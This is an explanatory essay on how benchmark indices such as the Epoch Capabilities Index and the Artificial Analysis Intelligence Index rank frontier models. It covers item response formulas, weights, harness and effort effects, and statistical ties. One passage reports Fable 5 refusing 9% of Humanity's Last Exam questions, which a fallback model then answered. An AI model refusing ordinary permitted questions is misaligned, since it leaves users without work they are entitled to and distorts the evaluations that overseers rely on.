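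*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapted this idea to language models, and it is now the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The index treats a whole benchmark as one item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model is expected to score 50% when C equals D.

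Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the first, which puts it ten points above that benchmark's difficulty. On the second, A scores 62% and model B scores 50%, which puts A five points above the difficulty and B level with it, so B is five points below A. B was not tested on the first benchmark, but the formula predicts that it would score about 62% there.

Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities by searching for values that fit all the published scores. It first adjusts the scores for guessing, so that a random guesser's score counts as zero, as its *Included benchmarks* explains.

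The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives September scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The next table uses the formula to show how well three benchmarks would separate a model at 166 from one at 164. The first two benchmarks are real, and the third is an imaginary one of the right difficulty.

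| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Score at 164 | Score at 166 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 98.0% | 98.7% | 0.7 points |
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 81.6% | 83.9% | 2.3 points |
| Imaginary | 165 | 0.21 | 44.8% | 55.2% | 10.5 points |

A steep benchmark separates models very well when their ability is close to its difficulty, but hardly at all when their ability is far above it. Ordering the top models of one family therefore requires new, hard tests, which have the fewest results.

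### Where the index is least certain

Since 2026, Epoch AI has fitted the index with a Bayesian model, which produces thousands of plausible sets of values instead of one. An AI model's score is its average across these sets, and the middle 90% of its values form its credible interval. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison of models as one benefit. For example, if Fable is above Opus in 2,600 of 4,000 sets, the probability that it is stronger is 65%. Counting sets is better than checking whether the two intervals overlap, because some uncertainty, such as the difficulty of a shared test, affects both models in the same way.

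The estimates are weakest for the hardest tests. Suppose a new benchmark is so hard that only two models can solve any of it, and they score 60% and 40%. For those scores, the formula requires

α × (capability of A − capability of B) = 0.81

A is 3.9 points stronger if the slope is 0.21 and 10.1 points stronger if it is 0.08. The weaker models all score near zero, so their scores do little to determine the slope at the top. The fit therefore relies on the two models' other scores and an assumption about typical slopes. More models at that level would help, but there are none for the strongest models.

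Epoch AI partly guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. But the index uses only each model's overall score on a benchmark, so it can't separate models in the same family by comparing their results on the same questions.

A model's score can also change when Epoch AI adds other models, because the new results change the estimated difficulties. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* criticizes this and recommends a system called ADeLe, which rates what each question demands on 18 scales, so a model's scores don't depend on which other models were tested. This solves the problem if the ratings are accurate, but the hardest questions are probably the hardest to rate.

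The bigger objection to ranking models by a single score is that it can hide a reversal in a particular skill. Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall, but Lee found that Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each model four scores instead of one. However, four of its ten runs reached a somewhat different solution, so there may not be enough data to determine four scales reliably.

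According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits its own version of the index and adds internal tests. This gives the company more evidence about its own models than outsiders have, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

### A weighted average of nine tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. It multiplies each test score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the parts of version 5:

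| Test | Kind of work | Weight | Questions or tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business software | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| GDP.pdf | Long documents | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | 70 | 3 |
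| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics research problems | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| HLE-Diamond | Refined Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is converted to the same scale as the other scores using the formula (Elo − 500) / 2,000, according to Raschka (2026). An 80-point Elo lead therefore adds 0.6 points to the index. Opus 5.5's lead over Sonnet 5.5 on FrontierCode, 46% to 42%, also adds 0.6 points. Sonnet's lead on Briefcase would cancel that advantage if it reached 80 Elo points. Someone who cares more about office work than code could reasonably choose different weights and reverse their order.

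A model that beats another on every test ranks higher under any positive weights. In Anthropic's November table, as reproduced by Journal du Net, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 in all nine rows that compare them, and Mythos 5.2 beats Opus in the tenth, on cybersecurity. Anthropic chose the tests, but Fable's lead fits the outside evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 points, seven more than Opus 5.5 had in October on a nearly identical version of the index.

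Small leads on the index mean much less. A rough calculation that leaves out AA-Briefcase and treats the tests as random samples of possible tasks gives each model's index a standard error of 0.8 to 1.5 points. The error is 0.8 if repeat runs are as informative as new questions, and 1.5 if they add nothing. Most of it comes from FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which carry 40% of the weight but have only 242 tasks between them. Opus 5.5's October lead over GPT-6 Astra, 58 to 57, is well within the margin of error. In January, The Decoder (2026) sensibly reported similarly close scores as a tie rather than a numbered list.

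At least 30% of the weight also comes from tests that are partly graded by a model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the same. This is reassuring for all but the closest pairs of models.

### When the test set changes

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaces tests that have become too easy or too public. In September, it dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. In October, it removed three more tests, including its version of GDPval. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train on, now carry 60% of the weight, up from 40%.

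Dropping easy questions can make a lead look bigger without adding evidence. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, and the index leaves out 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. Suppose one model in a family solves 54 of the 70 and another solves 52, and both solve all 30 easy ones. Their scores are 77% and 74% on the full test, but 60% and 55% on the hard subset. The gap grows from about three points to five, although the models still differ on the same questions and a paired test gives the same result.

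The choice of questions can also slightly favour models outside the group of seven. It drops 30 questions that all seven always got right. Another model may have failed a few of these, and those failures no longer count against it.

Because of such changes, index scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when Artificial Analysis moved to version 4 in January, though the models hadn't become worse. An evaluator who wants to compare an older model in the family with a newer one has to run both on the same version. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index that borrows from Epoch AI's method, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

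### Effort, tools and harness

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the index at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, while Haiku 5.5 scores 36 at maximum effort. Anthropic's smallest current model can therefore match or beat a much larger one running at low effort. Opus costs about ten times as much per task at maximum effort as at low effort ($10.04 versus $0.98).

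To find the most capable model in a family, an evaluator should compare each model at its best setting, which isn't always the highest one. For example, Astra's leading CritPt score came at high effort. A company choosing which model to use should instead compare them at the same cost or speed. Matching settings by name alone isn't a fair comparison, because "high" can mean a different amount of work for each model.

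Tools can also change the order. On Humanity's Last Exam, Mythos 5 beat the older Mythos Preview 59.0% to 56.8% without tools, but trailed it 64.5% to 64.7% with them. In the September comparison, tools raised Opus 5's score by 7.0 points and Fable 5.1's by only 4.1. Web search probably makes up for some of the weaker model's missing knowledge. The details of access also matter. According to hugobowne's *Humanity's Last Exam*, for Mythos Preview Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and had Opus 4.6 look for answers copied from such sources.

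A harness is the software that connects a model to a task by passing it information, running its tools and managing its memory. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. Astra got the higher score with software built to suit it, and a rival might also score higher with software built for it.

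A 37-point difference between harnesses is larger than almost any gap between the top models of one family. Smaller differences are common. For example, Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Anthropic's November table gives it 68.1%. A developer's own harness may suit all its models about equally, so the choice of harness is less of a problem when comparing models within a family than between companies, unless the developer tuned the harness on one of them.

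Safeguards can make it unclear which model an evaluator is testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one test, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus's answers counted, and much lower in tests that counted refusals as failures. If Opus got half of the refused questions right, it added 4.5 points to Fable 5's score. The combined score is useful to customers, who get the same fallback, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone.

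### Tie, partial order or ranking

A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two models are equal. In the example with 500 questions, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so A could be slightly worse or clearly better. The evaluator should call this pair unresolved. Many published "ties" are also unresolved pairs. To call two models practically equal, the evaluator should first decide how small a gap wouldn't matter, say one point, and then show that the whole interval lies between −1 and 1.

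A partial order ranks one model above another only when the evidence can separate them. The AA-3D leaderboard covers 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes. On it, Fable 5.2 has 1,271 Elo points, Sonnet 5.5 has 1,204 and Opus 5.5 has 1,202 (EconoTimes, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo*, 2026). The 95% intervals for Fable (1,246 to 1,297) and Sonnet (1,176 to 1,232) don't overlap. Fable is first, and the other two share second place.

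A full ranking requires a clear difference between every pair of models. Four models make six pairs, and with six comparisons, one difference may pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Raising the required z-score from 1.96 to about 2.6 keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%.

The table shows the results of applying these rules to the Claude models. The published scores are treated as unpaired, and each model is assumed to have run once on every question.

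| Kind of task | When an order is justified | Result for Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer key | The paired lead is clear and survives a recheck of disputed questions | With tools, Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 are unresolved. Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead of Opus 5.5 (74.2% to 67.7%) |
| Coding and research tasks with tests | The lead holds over several runs with the same harness and comparable effort | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are unresolved on FrontierCode (49.1% to 45.5%). Fable is probably ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science (74.6% to 58.7%) |
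| Open-ended work compared in pairs | The intervals are clearly apart and a different set of judges gives the same order | Fable 5.2 is first for 3D scenes. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are unresolved |
| General ability | One model leads on every test, or under any reasonable weights | Fable 5.2 is ahead of Opus 5.5. The order of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 depends on the task |

Two models from the same family can perform equally well on easy tasks even when one is clearly better on hard ones. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi finds Fable no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one person's impression, but it fits item response theory, which predicts that two models with abilities far above a task's difficulty will both almost always succeed.

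A standard that is too high for both models also produces a tie. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, so all six would tie if they were judged only on whether they met it.
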